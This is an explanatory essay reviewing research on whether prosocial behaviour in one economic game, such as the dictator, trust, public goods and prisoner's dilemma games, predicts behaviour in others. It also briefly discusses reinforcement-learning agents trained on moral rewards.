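# Whether prosocial dispositions learned in one game carry over to other strategic settings

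## The games, and what it means for behaviour to carry over

Economic games are short experimental tasks in which people divide, invest or contribute money under fixed rules, and one person's earnings depend partly on what someone else does. Psychologists have run them since the 1950s, and economists use them too, mostly to study prosocial behaviour, meaning actions that benefit others and usually require the person acting to give something up. Participants normally play anonymously and for real money, so appearing generous reduces their earnings.

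People differ a good deal in how they play, and researchers disagree about whether someone who gives freely in one game would also trust, cooperate or punish in another. Some think behaviour reflects a prosocial disposition, a lasting tendency to give something up so that others benefit. Others think people respond mostly to the incentive structure, the way a game's payoffs reward or penalise each combination of choices, so their behaviour changes when the payoffs do. People may also apply habits they learned in earlier games or in daily life. Researchers have recently studied a version of this question in AI systems by training them to act morally in one game and testing them in others.

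### The games

The dictator game is the simplest. One player, the dictator, receives 10 coins and decides how many to give to a recipient, who has no say. Since the recipient cannot reward or punish the choice, researchers take the gift as a measure of altruism or fairness, though they disagree about which. *Economic Games* (Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues, 2021), a guide for researchers who use these tasks, reports that dictators give about 30% on average. Around a third of people keep everything, and another third give half or more.

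In the ultimatum game, the recipient gains a veto. The proposer offers some of the 10 coins, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. Proposers offer about 40%, and responders almost always refuse offers below 10% but hardly ever refuse 40% or more. If responders cared only about money, they would take 1 coin over none, and a proposer who knew this would offer 1. Researchers usually interpret a refusal as willingness to give up money to punish unfairness, although spite would produce the same refusal. Offers are harder to interpret, because a kind proposer and a merely cautious one may both offer half. Experimenters can distinguish the two by weakening the veto in steps. For example, a refusal might destroy only half the money, and then none of it, which makes the game a dictator game again. A proposer who offers half under a full veto and nothing without one was being cautious.

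The third-party punishment game adds a bystander to the dictator game. In the version that *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms* describes, the dictator has 10 points and the bystander 5, and each point the bystander spends takes 3 from the dictator. If the dictator keeps all 10 and the bystander spends 2, the dictator finishes with 4, the bystander with 3, and the recipient with nothing. Because the bystander loses points over a wrong done to somebody else, researchers treat the spending as a measure of how much people will give up to uphold a norm.

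The trust game has two decisions. Suppose that the trustor and the trustee each start with 3 points. If the trustor sends all 3, the experimenter triples them and the trustee holds 12. The trustee can then keep all 12, leaving the trustor with nothing, or send back 6 so that both finish with 6. Researchers use the first transfer to measure trust and the second to measure trustworthiness. Trustors typically send half of what they have, and trustees return about 37% of the tripled sum, so trusting a stranger roughly breaks even. The first transfer is a slightly imperfect measure of trust, since a trustor might send points out of concern for the trustee, or purely for profit, expecting more back.

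In the public goods game, members of a group choose how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. In an example from Fehr (2004), each person has 20 and the experimenter doubles the pot, so everyone earns 20 if nobody contributes and 40 if everybody contributes everything. In a group of four, however, each coin contributed returns only half a coin to the contributor. A lone contributor of 20 would end with 10, while the other three would end with 30 each. The game is a social dilemma because each player gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does. Contributions average roughly 40% of what people hold, and researchers use them as a measure of cooperation.

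The prisoner's dilemma is the same situation with only two players and two choices, cooperate or defect. In the example that Thielmann, Böhm and their co-authors use, two cooperators earn 5 each and two defectors earn 3 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 7 and the cooperator 1. A player earns 2 more by defecting whatever the partner does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. About 47% of players cooperate, though the rate ranges from 5% to 97% across studies. Part of that range comes from the payoffs, since people cooperate more when the temptation to defect is smaller.

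A defector in this game may be greedy or may expect the partner to defect. One variant adds an option to withdraw for a fixed payment. A player who defects in the ordinary game but withdraws when given the option probably defected out of mistrust.

Swapping two payoffs at a time turns the prisoner's dilemma into other games. The table shows one player's earnings, and the partner's earnings follow the same rules.

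| Game | Both cooperate | Cooperates alone | Defects alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Stag hunt | 7 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Chicken | 5 | 3 | 7 | 1 |

The stag hunt takes its name from two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Even a selfish player does best by matching the partner, cooperating with a cooperator and defecting against a defector. Choosing to cooperate is therefore better evidence of what a player expects of the partner than of any willingness to sacrifice. The stag hunt is not a social dilemma by the strict definition above.

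Chicken, also known as the snowdrift game, has the opposite pattern. *Cooperating to show that you care* uses the example of two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would rather the other did the shovelling, but the worst outcome is that neither does. A player's best reply is therefore to cooperate if the other defects and to defect if the other cooperates. Researchers use chicken to study how people yield or hold out. A player who cooperates may be generous or may just be afraid of the worst outcome.

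A single decision rarely isolates a single motive, and different games allow different motives to affect behaviour. Popov and Thielmann (2024), in *The core tendencies underlying prosocial behavior*, tested this idea on 2,479 people who filled in personality questionnaires and played six games for money. They expected unconditional concern for others to predict behaviour where a player can safely exploit someone, and beliefs about other people's prosociality to predict it where a player depends on someone whose choice is still unknown. Beliefs did predict behaviour in both games with that kind of dependence, but unconditional concern predicted it in only one of the two games that offered a chance to exploit. The usual labels for the games are therefore reasonable starting points, but they shouldn't be treated as established facts about what each game measures.

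### What "carry over" can mean

Researchers say that prosocial behaviour "generalises" when they mean quite different things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

Cross-game consistency is the extent to which people who are more prosocial than others in one game are also more prosocial in another. People can be consistent in this sense even if they behave differently in each game. For example, suppose three people give 0, 3 and 5 coins as dictators and offer 4, 5 and 6 as proposers in the ultimatum game. All three offer more as proposers, the first by 4 coins, but their ranking stays the same. Researchers measure consistency by having the same people play several games and correlating their behaviour across them.

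The answer also depends on how different the tasks are. In *Physiological synchrony in the context of cooperation*, Behrens (2020) had 74 people play three versions of the prisoner's dilemma, one of which involved pulling a rope, and do three tasks that were more natural, such as hunting for eggs and solving puzzles together. Behaviour in the three dilemmas clustered together, but not with behaviour in the natural tasks. The sample was small, and skill at puzzles may have masked any willingness to help, but the result gives reason not to assume that people who behave consistently across games also do so in everyday life.

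Spillover is the causal claim that experience of one game changes how people play another. The natural test is to randomly assign people to different first games, give everyone the same second game, and compare how the groups play it. A correlation between play in the two games cannot establish spillover, because people might have played the second game the same way without the first. Spillover can also distort a correlation. If a trustee cheats someone in the trust game and the victim then gives less as a dictator, part of the correlation comes from that experience and would disappear if the victim had met a kinder partner.

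In the remaining meaning, which matters most for trained agents, what carries over is the player's aim. Suppose one player always cooperates and another picks whichever action makes the two players' combined earnings largest. In the table's prisoner's dilemma, both players always cooperate, because cooperating raises the total by 2 whatever the partner does. Their behaviour can differ in chicken if the payoff for defecting alone is raised from 7 to 9. Two cooperators still earn 10 between them, but a cooperator and a defector now earn 12. With a partner who is sure to cooperate, the player who wants the largest total should therefore defect, while the habitual cooperator will still cooperate. An observer who counted only cooperative moves would conclude that prosocial behaviour had carried over in the habitual cooperator, even though the player who defected is the one who kept the prosocial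 aim.

### A model of one decision

To see what a correlation between games can reveal, it helps to write a decision as a sum:

decision = game's average + (game's sensitivity × person's disposition) + game-specific influences + noise

Suppose a dictator has 10 coins and the average gift is 3. This person's disposition is one unit above average, and each unit adds 1.5 coins in this game. The person also feels entitled to money from the experimenter, which lowers gifts in this game by 0.5, and a momentary whim adds 0.5. The gift comes to 4.5 coins. In another game the disposition would be the same, but everything else in the sum could differ. If that game's sensitivity to disposition were near zero, we could learn almost nothing about the person's disposition from their choice, however strong it was.

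Noise covers whatever would come out differently if the same person played the same game again: misread instructions, a passing mood, a slip of the finger. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variance, or spread between people, that is not noise. Low reliability makes people look less consistent than they are. If the true correlation between two measures is r, the correlation that researchers can expect to observe is

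observed r = true r × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

With a true correlation of 0.5 and reliabilities of 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. In the model, if both games are equally sensitive to the disposition and share nothing else, 30% of the variance in each game comes from the disposition, 30% from game-specific influences and 40% from noise. The disposition therefore accounts for half of the stable variance in each game, although someone who saw only the 0.3 might conclude that people hardly have a general disposition.

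Researchers can reduce the effect of this noise by having people make each decision several times and averaging the results. If the noise is independent from one decision to the next, averaging two decisions raises reliability from 0.6 to 0.75 and the observed correlation in the example from 0.3 to about 0.38.

Real reliabilities seem to be higher than 0.6. *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) puts the correlation between a person's play in the same game on two occasions at around 0.70 to 0.80, and the correlation between different games at around 0.40. Correcting the second figure for the first gives a true correlation of roughly 0.50 to 0.57. *Does Cooperation in the Laboratory Reflect the Operation of a Broad Trait?* (McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues, 2018) reports similar correlations of 0.47 to 0.56 between the roles of dictator, trustor and trustee.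 In that study, 276 people played six rounds in each role, and statistical models separated round-to-round noise from stable differences. The two sets of estimates agree less closely than they appear to, because the six rounds took place in one sitting and the models cannot filter out the effect of a person's mood or misunderstanding that day. A model with only one common factor and noise also fitted the data badly, so a game-specific term is needed.

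Statistically, the disposition term is just whatever the games have in common. McAuliffe and his co-authors point out that laboratory games share more than a chance to be prosocial: the money is a windfall, the partner is anonymous, and the two players will probably never meet again. A person who reacts in a particular way to that odd situation would look consistent across every laboratory game, even without any lasting tendency to help people outside the laboratory.

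### How much a correlation of 0.4 is worth

A correlation of 0.4 means that one measure explains 16% of the variance in the other (0.4 squared), which sounds like very little. Another way to read it is to ask how often a person's side of the median stays the same. If the two measures follow a bivariate normal distribution, the familiar bell curve extended to two variables, someone above the median in one game has a probability of

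1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

of being above the median in the other. At r = 0.4 this is about 63%. With no correlation it would be 50%, at 0.3 it is about 60%, and at 0.5 it is 67%. Even playing the same game again, with a correlation of 0.75, would put only about 77% of the above-average people back in the upper half.

These figures are approximate because decisions in games do not follow a bell curve. A third of dictators give nothing, for example, and the prisoner's dilemma allows only two choices. But the figures give a fair sense of scale. At a correlation of 0.4, knowing how someone played one game raises the chance of guessing their behaviour in the next from 50% to somewhat over 60%, which is useful for describing a population but quite weak for predicting one person.

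### Agents that learn from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. The training procedure then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to higher reward become more likely. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a policy might be to copy the partner's last move. The reward can be the game's own payoff, or researchers can compute it from a moral rule, such as a penalty for defecting against a partner who has just cooperated. A language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict what comes next, can be trained in the same way. It reads a description of the game, produces a word that stands for an action, and receives a reward, and the procedure then slightly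 changes the model's internal numbers. Further training of an already trained model on a narrower task is called fine-tuning. Researchers who train moral agents on the prisoner's dilemma choose their own payoffs, ranked in the same order as those in the table. The choice of game limits what the reward can teach. If the reward is the players' combined earnings, then with the table's payoffs an agent that works out the total and one that always cooperates both receive the highest reward, so training on that game alone cannot favour one policy over the other.

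## The case for one cooperative disposition across games

The best-known case for a general cooperative disposition is *Humans display a 'cooperative phenotype' that is domain general and temporally stable* (Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand, 2014). In biology, a phenotype is an organism's observable traits, whatever mix of genes and environment produced them. Peysakhovich and colleagues use the word for a lasting inclination to accept a personal loss so that others benefit. The term does not imply that the inclination is genetic, and Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017) point out in *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* that games cannot show whether its origin is genetic or environmental.

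Peysakhovich and his co-authors collected thousands of decisions from more than 1,400 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They measured cooperation in the dictator game, the public goods game and both roles of the trust game. Players could not build reputations, so generosity could not bring them later gains. The researchers also measured punishment, including which offers people refused in the ultimatum game, and ran an auction in which everyone pays their bid, win or lose, so competitive bidding destroys money.

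People who were more cooperative in one game tended to be more cooperative in the others. Reigstad and her co-authors later found a correlation of 0.31 between dictator gifts and public goods contributions among 582 other Americans, and they describe the correlation in the original data as similar. Factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying variables that could explain many correlations, separated the decisions into a cooperative group and a punishing group.

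Two further results strengthen the case. First, cooperative decisions that people made an average of 124 days apart correlated as strongly as decisions they made in the same session, which a passing mood or a misreading of the instructions that day could not produce. Second, cooperative play correlated with people's own reports of how they behave outside games, and with a real-effort measure, in which people help by working instead of giving money. This makes it harder to argue that the games measure only what people do with an experimenter's money, although someone eager to please researchers might still score highly on everything.

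Cooperation did not correlate with punishing norm violations or with restraint in the auction. The lack of correlation with punishment supports the case for a cooperative disposition in one respect. Punishing costs money too, so if cooperative players were just careless with small sums, or happy to spend a windfall, they should also have punished more.

The researchers claim that someone who pays a cost to benefit others in one setting is more likely to do so in another setting, and months later. They do not claim that all the games share a single motive. A trustor may send money in the hope of a profit, while a dictator has nothing to gain by giving. Several motives that tend to occur in the same people could produce this pattern of behaviour.

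### Games played months apart

When people play several games in a row, spillover or a wish to look consistent can distort the correlations between their choices. Yamagishi, Mifune and colleagues (2013), in *Is behavioral pro-sociality game-specific?*, reduced this problem by leaving several months between any two games. The same people played two prisoner's dilemmas, a trust game in both roles, a dictator game and a faith game. In a faith game, the player chooses between a fixed payment and whatever a dictator, who doesn't know about the choice, has decided to give. The researchers found strong consistency in people's behavior across all five games.

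Yamagishi and colleagues also found that players' behaviour matched what they expected of other players. Consistently prosocial players differed from the rest in how they perceived the games and in their social value orientation, which is how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and someone else. Yamagishi and colleagues therefore conclude that differences in play can reflect both general social preferences and how people see the situation, including what they expect others to do.

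It is hard to say how much of the correlation comes from a cooperative disposition and how much from expectations about others. Expectations cannot explain all of it, because gifts in the dictator game correlate with cooperation in other games even though nothing the recipient does affects the dictator's earnings. Expectations may also depend on the disposition, since generous people may judge others by themselves and so expect generosity.

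Matsumoto, Yamagishi and colleagues (2016), in *Prosocial Behavior Increases with Age across Five Economic Games*, used a similar design with 408 Tokyo residents aged 20 to 59, and their results allow an estimate of how large the consistency is. They standardised each person's score in five games, most of them months apart, and averaged the scores. The average had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.85. Alpha estimates the reliability of a score that combines several parts, and for five standardised parts it is

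alpha = 5r / (1 + 4r)

where r is the average correlation between two parts. An alpha of 0.85 therefore implies an average correlation of about 0.53 between games. By the median rule from the previous section, 68% of people who are above the median in one of these games would be above it in another.

That is well above the usual figure of about 0.40, probably partly because three of the five scores averaged several decisions. For example, one prisoner's dilemma had nine rounds with different stakes and orders of play. But the other two games were single decisions, so averaging cannot explain all of the difference. The participants had also stayed in a long research project and played for sums of around 1,000 yen, which some of them actually received. This may have made them more careful than people clicking through an online survey.

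### Larger samples and other countries

Reigstad and her co-authors tested the idea on more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. Most belonged to a Norwegian panel recruited at random from the population registry. The Norwegians played a dictator game and a public goods game in one wave of the survey. About four months later, they played a prisoner's dilemma and a second dictator game, in which the least generous of three players could lose money as a punishment. Not everyone played every game, so the correlations come from much smaller groups than the full sample.

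| Pair of games in Norway | Time between them | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator and public goods | Same wave | 605 | 0.22 |
| Dictator and dictator with punishment | Four months | 902 | 0.25 |
| Public goods and dictator with punishment | Four months | 450 | 0.24 |
| Public goods and prisoner's dilemma | Four months | 456 | 0.13 |
| Prisoner's dilemma and dictator with punishment | Same wave | 1,026 | 0.12 |
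| Dictator and prisoner's dilemma | Four months | 915 | 0.05 |

These correlations are small. A correlation of 0.22 means that one game explains about 5% of the variance in the other. It also means that 57% of people above the median in one game would be above it in the other, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation of 0.05 between the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma is not statistically distinguishable from zero. In the other countries, the correlation between dictator gifts and public goods contributions was 0.31 for the Americans but only 0.12 for 199 Swedes and 0.13 for 320 Austrians.

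Even so, two rows of the table are quite good evidence for a general disposition. Public goods contributions predicted dictator giving four months later (0.24) about as well as earlier dictator giving did (0.25). If people had a separate, stable habit for each game, one dictator game should have predicted the other much better than a public goods game did. The comparison is imperfect because the threat of punishment gives a selfish dictator a reason to share.

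The prisoner's dilemma fits less well. It allows only two choices, which loses information, but not enough to explain the gap, because splitting a bell-shaped variable at the median lowers its correlations by only about a fifth. Perhaps cooperation there depends more on what players expect of their partner, which doesn't matter in the dictator game. Low stakes may also play a part, since only eight of the 1,079 people who played the Norwegian prisoner's dilemma received any money for it, and many may not have thought hard about their choice.

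Reigstad and colleagues also looked at stability over time in two ways. They first sorted the Norwegians into types, as Peysakhovich and his co-authors had done with their American sample. "Defectors" gave nothing in either of the first two games, "super-cooperators" gave everything in both, and "cooperators" gave something in between. In the second wave, defectors cooperated about 30% of the time in Norway and 21% in the United States, cooperators about 50% in both countries, and super-cooperators about 60%. The order of the types held in both countries, though Norwegian defectors still cooperated half as often as Norwegian super-cooperators.

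The researchers also calculated an individual stability score, equal to one minus the absolute difference between a person's average decisions in the first and second waves, with decisions on a scale from 0 to 1. In the combined Norwegian and American data, 70.8% of people scored above 0.67, which the researchers call high stability, and 7.5% scored below 0.33. But if each person's two averages were independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 56% would still score above 0.67 and about 11% below 0.33. The 56% would be higher still if most people gave middling amounts, so the correlations over four months are better evidence of stability.

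### Replications since 2020

Claessens, Sibley and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative and conformist behavioural preferences predict the dual dimensions of political ideology*, repeated most of the original games with 991 New Zealanders and registered their predictions in advance. Participants played eight games in random order, for real money, and learned their earnings only at the end, so no one could react to how a partner had treated them. Most of the cooperative decisions correlated with each other, with coefficients between 0.08 and 0.29. Cooperation and punishment again formed separate groups.

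The researchers used principal components analysis, which combines many measures into a few composite scores that keep as much of the variance as possible. Two components, one for cooperation and one for punishment, captured 44% of the variance in the seven decisions from the earlier work. Two components would capture about 29% if the seven decisions were completely unrelated, so the decisions are partly related, but more than half of the variance is specific to single decisions or noise.

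The two-part pattern remained when Claessens and his co-authors added two stag hunts, and they take this as a sign that the phenotype extends beyond games in which players can exploit each other. The result also fits Yamagishi's view. Cooperation in a stag hunt depends mostly on confidence in the other players, so whatever the games have in common probably includes expectations as well as generosity.

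About eighteen months later, 631 of the New Zealanders played again. *Cooperative phenotype predicts political ideology eighteen months later* (Claessens, Sibley and colleagues) estimated each person's general cooperativeness from what their dictator, trust and public goods decisions had in common. The model also allowed a person's decisions in the same game to correlate over time, so that a stable habit specific to the dictator game, for example, would not count as general cooperativeness. The first estimate predicted the second with a standardised coefficient of 0.65, where 1 would have meant that everyone kept their position relative to the others. Because this method removes most of the noise in single decisions, 0.65 is evidence that the tendency lasts but also changes.

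Other researchers have used a wider range of tasks. *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study* tested the same people in ten situations, including division of labour and coordination, and reports that behaviour was consistent and that different aspects of cooperativeness correlated. In *Cooperation across multiple game theoretical paradigms is increased by fear*, charitable gifts, restraint in using a shared resource and helping in a computer game all correlated positively with giving, trust and contributions in the standard games. Mullett, McDonald and Brown (2020), in *Cooperation in public goods games predicts behaviour in incentive-matched binary dilemmas*, present their results as further evidence of stable prosociality.

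The links weaken as the tasks become less similar. In *Prosociality in the economic Dictator Game is associated with less parochialism*, Mosleh, Stewart and colleagues (2020) had 4,846 online workers vote in two randomly chosen teams. Each team earned most if its own colour won, but everyone earned nothing if neither colour reached a large majority. People who later gave more as dictators were more willing to vote for the other team to avoid deadlock, but the standardised coefficients were only 0.05 early in the game and 0.08 near the end. In a sample this large, a link that small can be statistically clear but nearly useless for predicting what any one person will do.

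In the first New Zealand study, cooperative people were also less inclined to favour hierarchy between social groups (coefficient -0.24). *Cooperative phenotype predicts climate change belief and pro-environmental behaviour* reports a link with environmental views and habits among 897 people, but they came from the same national survey, so this doesn't independently confirm that the phenotype exists.

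A result from the United States is less encouraging. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. They then asked a language model to predict each person's answers and choices. Given the interviews and survey answers, the model predicted personality scores better than it did from demographic facts alone, but it predicted choices in five economic games no better. If a broad disposition shapes those choices, one might expect two hours of conversation to reveal some trace of it. The model may have missed that trace, or single choices may be too erratic to predict well.

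### Are the correlations small because decisions are noisy?

Defenders of a general disposition can reasonably argue that a correlation of 0.2 between games understates the true relationship, because a single choice is a noisy measure of a person and noise lowers correlations. The strength of this argument depends on how noisy the choices are.

The correlation of 0.70 to 0.80 that Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet give for repeated play of the same game may be too high for single decisions. Choices in the two Norwegian dictator games, played four months apart, correlated at only 0.25, although the threat of punishment in the second game probably lowered the correlation. Park and colleagues had participants replay the same five games after two weeks. Their second choices differed from their first by an average of 0.21, on a scale where random guesses differed by 0.39.

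The table applies the correction from the previous section to the correlation between dictator gifts and public goods contributions. It first uses a reliability of 0.75, then 0.5, an assumed value for noisier decisions.

| Sample | Observed correlation | If reliability is 0.75 | If reliability is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| United States | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.62 |

In the previous section's simple model, the true correlation is also the disposition's share of the stable variance in each game, so these reliabilities would put that share between about 30% and 60%. Small correlations therefore don't rule out a general disposition, since noise can shrink them, but this doesn't prove that the disposition is the main influence on people's choices.

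The argument also does not work for every pair of games. Correcting for measurement error raises the Norwegian correlation between the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma only from 0.05 to about 0.1, even assuming a reliability of 0.5.

The correction can also overestimate the correlation between games. When people play everything in one session, as the New Zealanders did in about 22 minutes, a bad mood or general confusion can raise the observed correlation, and dividing by a low reliability then inflates the error further. Studies that separated the games by months are safer from this problem, so the Tokyo results deserve more weight than their sample size alone would suggest. Even a perfect correction would not identify what the games share, which McAuliffe and colleagues suspect may be narrower than a broad trait.

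Finally, a high true correlation does not make the next choice easy to predict. Suppose that the average correlation between single decisions in different games is r, and that we average a person's standardised decisions in k games to predict a decision in a new one. The expected correlation is

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))

If decisions in any two games correlate at r = 0.2, a decision in one explains 4% of the variance in the other. Averaging a person's decisions over four games raises the correlation with a new game to 0.32, which explains 10%. Averaging over an unlimited number of games would raise it to √0.2, or about 0.45, which explains 20%. We would then know the person's disposition almost exactly, and the remaining 80% would come from the new game and from chance.

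## The case that behaviour is specific to the game

Payoffs and players' expectations of one another change from game to game, and these changes could explain much of the behaviour that a general disposition does not. On this view, someone who contributes generously in one game and nothing in the next may have acted on the same preferences both times. A more radical version holds that even the preferences don't carry over, because bargaining and contributing to a common pot bring out different motives, and a person can feel one strongly and the other hardly at all.

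### How one preference produces different choices

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published an influential model of such preferences in 1999. Their model of inequality aversion assumes that people want money but dislike earning less than others, and also dislike earning more. With two players,

utility = own earnings − α × (partner's lead) − β × (own lead)

where the lead of anyone who isn't ahead counts as zero. Economists call α the envy weight and β the guilt weight. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β lies between 0 and 1 and is no larger than α, so people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. For a purely selfish person, both weights are zero.

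In a hypothetical public goods game, two players hold 10 tokens each, and every token in the pot returns m tokens to each player. One player has a guilt weight of 0.4 and knows that the partner has contributed all 10.

At m = 0.7, matching the partner's contribution gives both players 14. Keeping everything gives the player 17 and the partner 7, but guilt over the lead of 10 reduces the player's utility by 0.4 × 10 = 4, to 13, so the player contributes.

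At m = 0.5, matching gives both players 10. Keeping everything gives the player 15 and the partner 5. The same deduction for guilt lowers the player's utility to 11, which is still more than 10, so the player keeps the money.

The general rule follows from a single token. Holding it back earns the player an extra 1 − m and increases the player's lead by 1, which costs β. The player therefore matches the partner's contribution only if

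β > 1 − m

The threshold is 0.3 in the first game and 0.5 in the second, and a guilt weight of 0.4 falls between them. The player stops contributing at m = 0.5, where the pot creates no extra money, and also at m = 0.55, where full contributions leave both players better off than none. At m = 0.55, matching gives 11, while keeping everything gives 15.5 − 4 = 11.5.

Expectations matter just as much when the player has to choose without knowing the partner's contribution. Suppose m is 0.7 again and the partner will contribute either everything or nothing. A player with a guilt weight of 0.4 and no envy should contribute only if the partner is more than 75% likely to contribute. With an envy weight of 0.85, the average that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, the threshold rises to 92%. Two people with identical preferences can therefore make opposite choices because one trusts the partner slightly more.

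This is one explanation of conditional cooperation, or cooperating to the extent that others do or are expected to. The model also predicts that, given the same expectations, anyone who feels enough guilt to contribute at m = 0.55 should also contribute at m = 0.7, which fits the view that people have stable dispositions. If the weights are real and lasting features of people, researchers should be able to measure them in one game and use them to predict choices in another.

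### Measuring the weights in one game and testing them in another

Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) ran this test in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*. They had 72 people play four two-player games once each, without learning any results until the end, and analysed the 61 whose choices were orderly enough to give exact weights.

They measured envy in the ultimatum game. Someone indifferent between accepting £4 out of £20 and refusing it has an envy weight of 4/12 = 1/3, because the £4 just makes up for being £12 behind. They measured guilt in a modified dictator game, in which people chose either to keep £20 and leave the other player nothing or to have both players receive the same amount. Someone indifferent between keeping the £20 and both players getting £12 would give up £8 to remove a lead of £20, so their guilt weight is 8/20 = 0.4.

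The researchers then used the weights to predict four other decisions: a proposer's offer in the ultimatum game, a contribution in the public goods game above with m = 0.7, and two decisions in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, where the second player sees the first player's choice before choosing. In that dilemma, two cooperators earned £14 each, while a second player who defected against a cooperator earned £17 and left the cooperator with £7.

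| Decision | Who should make it, according to the model | Number who should | Number who did | How individuals chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | Guilt above 0.5 | 33 | 29 | 18 of the 33 with high guilt, 11 of the 26 with low guilt |
| Contribute nothing to the pot | Guilt below 0.3 | 20 | 17 | 7 of the 20 with low guilt, 10 of the 41 with high guilt |
| Cooperate as first player | Envy below 0.52 | 30 | 21 | 10 of the 30 with low envy, 11 of the 31 with high envy |
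| Defect against a cooperator | Guilt below 0.3 | 20 | 38 | 16 of the 20 with low guilt, 22 of the 41 with high guilt |

For the first three decisions, the model predicts roughly how many people will make each choice, but not which people. For example, it predicts that 20 people will contribute nothing. Seventeen did, but only seven of them were among the 20 predicted. A researcher who had measured guilt in one sample and contributions in another would have seen two similar totals and counted them as a success for the model. For the last decision, the model greatly underestimates how many people defected, but it correctly predicts that people with little guilt were more likely to defect.

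Blanco and colleagues conclude that the model fits behaviour driven by different motives in different games, such as a dislike of inequality in one and a wish to return kindness in another, and that these motives are only weakly related within a person. The correlation between envy and guilt weights was −0.03, although Fehr and Schmidt had assumed it was positive. If Blanco and colleagues are right, weights from one game will predict behaviour only in games where the same motives dominate, and researchers can't easily tell in advance which games those are.

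Defenders of a general disposition can again argue that single decisions are noisy. With only 61 people, the study would also miss a true correlation as small as 0.2 between two measures about two times in three.

The decisions were also related in ways that the weights do not capture. Cooperating with a cooperator correlated at 0.41 with contributions to the pot and at 0.49 with offers in the ultimatum game. Twenty of the 61 people were consistent across four decisions. Nine of them offered half, cooperated in both positions of the prisoner's dilemma and contributed at least half their money, and the other eleven did none of these things. If the four decisions had been unrelated, only about eight people would be expected to be consistent. The experiment is therefore better evidence against inequality aversion as the link between behaviour in different games than against there being any link.

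But some of that consistency may come from expectations. People who cooperated as second player also tended to cooperate as first player (correlation 0.43), which inequality aversion does not explain well. Blanco and colleagues suggest that people who would return a favour expect others to do the same, so they feel safer going first.

### Changing the payoffs for the same person

Second players in a sequential prisoner's dilemma don't have to guess what their partner will do, so researchers can use their choices to study incentives without the complication of expectations. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022) had 106 online workers and 143 students in Nottingham play eight such games with different payoffs. Players decided in advance how they would respond to cooperation and to defection, and learned no results between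 games.

Two cooperators always earned 500 points each. A second player who defected against a cooperator earned 600 or 800, and the partner was left with between 20 and 180. According to the Fehr–Schmidt model, a second player should return cooperation if

guilt weight > (gain from defecting) / (lead that defecting creates)

The rule is the same as before. In the public goods game at m = 0.7, keeping everything gains 3 and creates a lead of 10, so the threshold is again 0.3. The table shows the game with nearly the lowest threshold and the game with the highest.

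| Result of defecting against a cooperator | Threshold | Conditional cooperators among online workers | Conditional cooperators among students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player earns 600, partner earns 40 | 100/560 = 0.18 | 48% | 48% |
| Player earns 800, partner earns 180 | 300/620 = 0.48 | 27% | 32% |

A person with a guilt weight of 0.4 should return cooperation in six of the eight games and defect in the other two. More than 70% of people in each sample did change strategy at least once. Only 13% of the online workers were conditional cooperators in every game, and another 13% defected in every game. Among the students, the figures were 10% and 19%.

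That last figure is weaker evidence against stable types than it seems. If everyone had a fixed strategy but slipped in one game out of ten, only 43% would get through eight games without a slip, and the other 57% would seem to have changed strategy. The stronger evidence against stable types is that the changes followed the payoffs. People were more likely to return cooperation when defecting gained them less and when it hurt their partner more, although not all of these differences were statistically significant.

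Selfish people who make mistakes would produce part of the same pattern, because mistakes are more common when they cost little. Baader and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which 97 students each played 64 games as second player, enough to estimate each person's concern for the partner separately from their errors. Six students always cooperated and 12 always chose whatever earned them most. The researchers could estimate how much weight 70 of the others put on their partner's earnings. This weight averaged 0.41 and was significantly above zero for 64 of them.

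For those 70 people, a model with selfish preferences and errors reproduced 80% of choices, and adding concern for the partner raised this to 89%. The researchers fitted the weights to the same choices they were explaining, so these percentages overstate how well the models would predict new choices. Still, the improvement remained on a measure that penalises extra parameters.

The payoffs had a very large effect on cooperation in this experiment. When defecting paid 1,000 instead of 500, about 20% of second players cooperated. When it paid 400, so that cooperating was also the selfish choice, 97% did.

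Concern for the partner may also depend on who is ahead. First players could never earn more than second players, and the average weight they put on their partner's earnings was −0.11. Different people played the two roles, so this isn't direct evidence that one person's concern changes with position, but it fits the assumption that people care less about someone who is doing better than they are.

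Other games show similar effects. In *Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?*, Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues (2020) used eight prisoner's dilemmas that differed in how strongly a player's own interest conflicted with the pair's. Among 178 Belgian students, about three-quarters cooperated when the conflict was weakest and about half when it was strongest. Mullett and colleagues told 114 people that their partner would cooperate and asked for their response. The defection rate was 54% in the prisoner's dilemma and 64% in chicken, but only 10% in the stag hunt, where the selfish reply to cooperation is to cooperate.

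These results show that incentives change how often people cooperate, but they don't refute the idea of a general disposition. Evidence against consistency across games would have to show that changing the payoffs alters how people rank in cooperativeness, as well as the average rate of cooperation, and that requires a different test.

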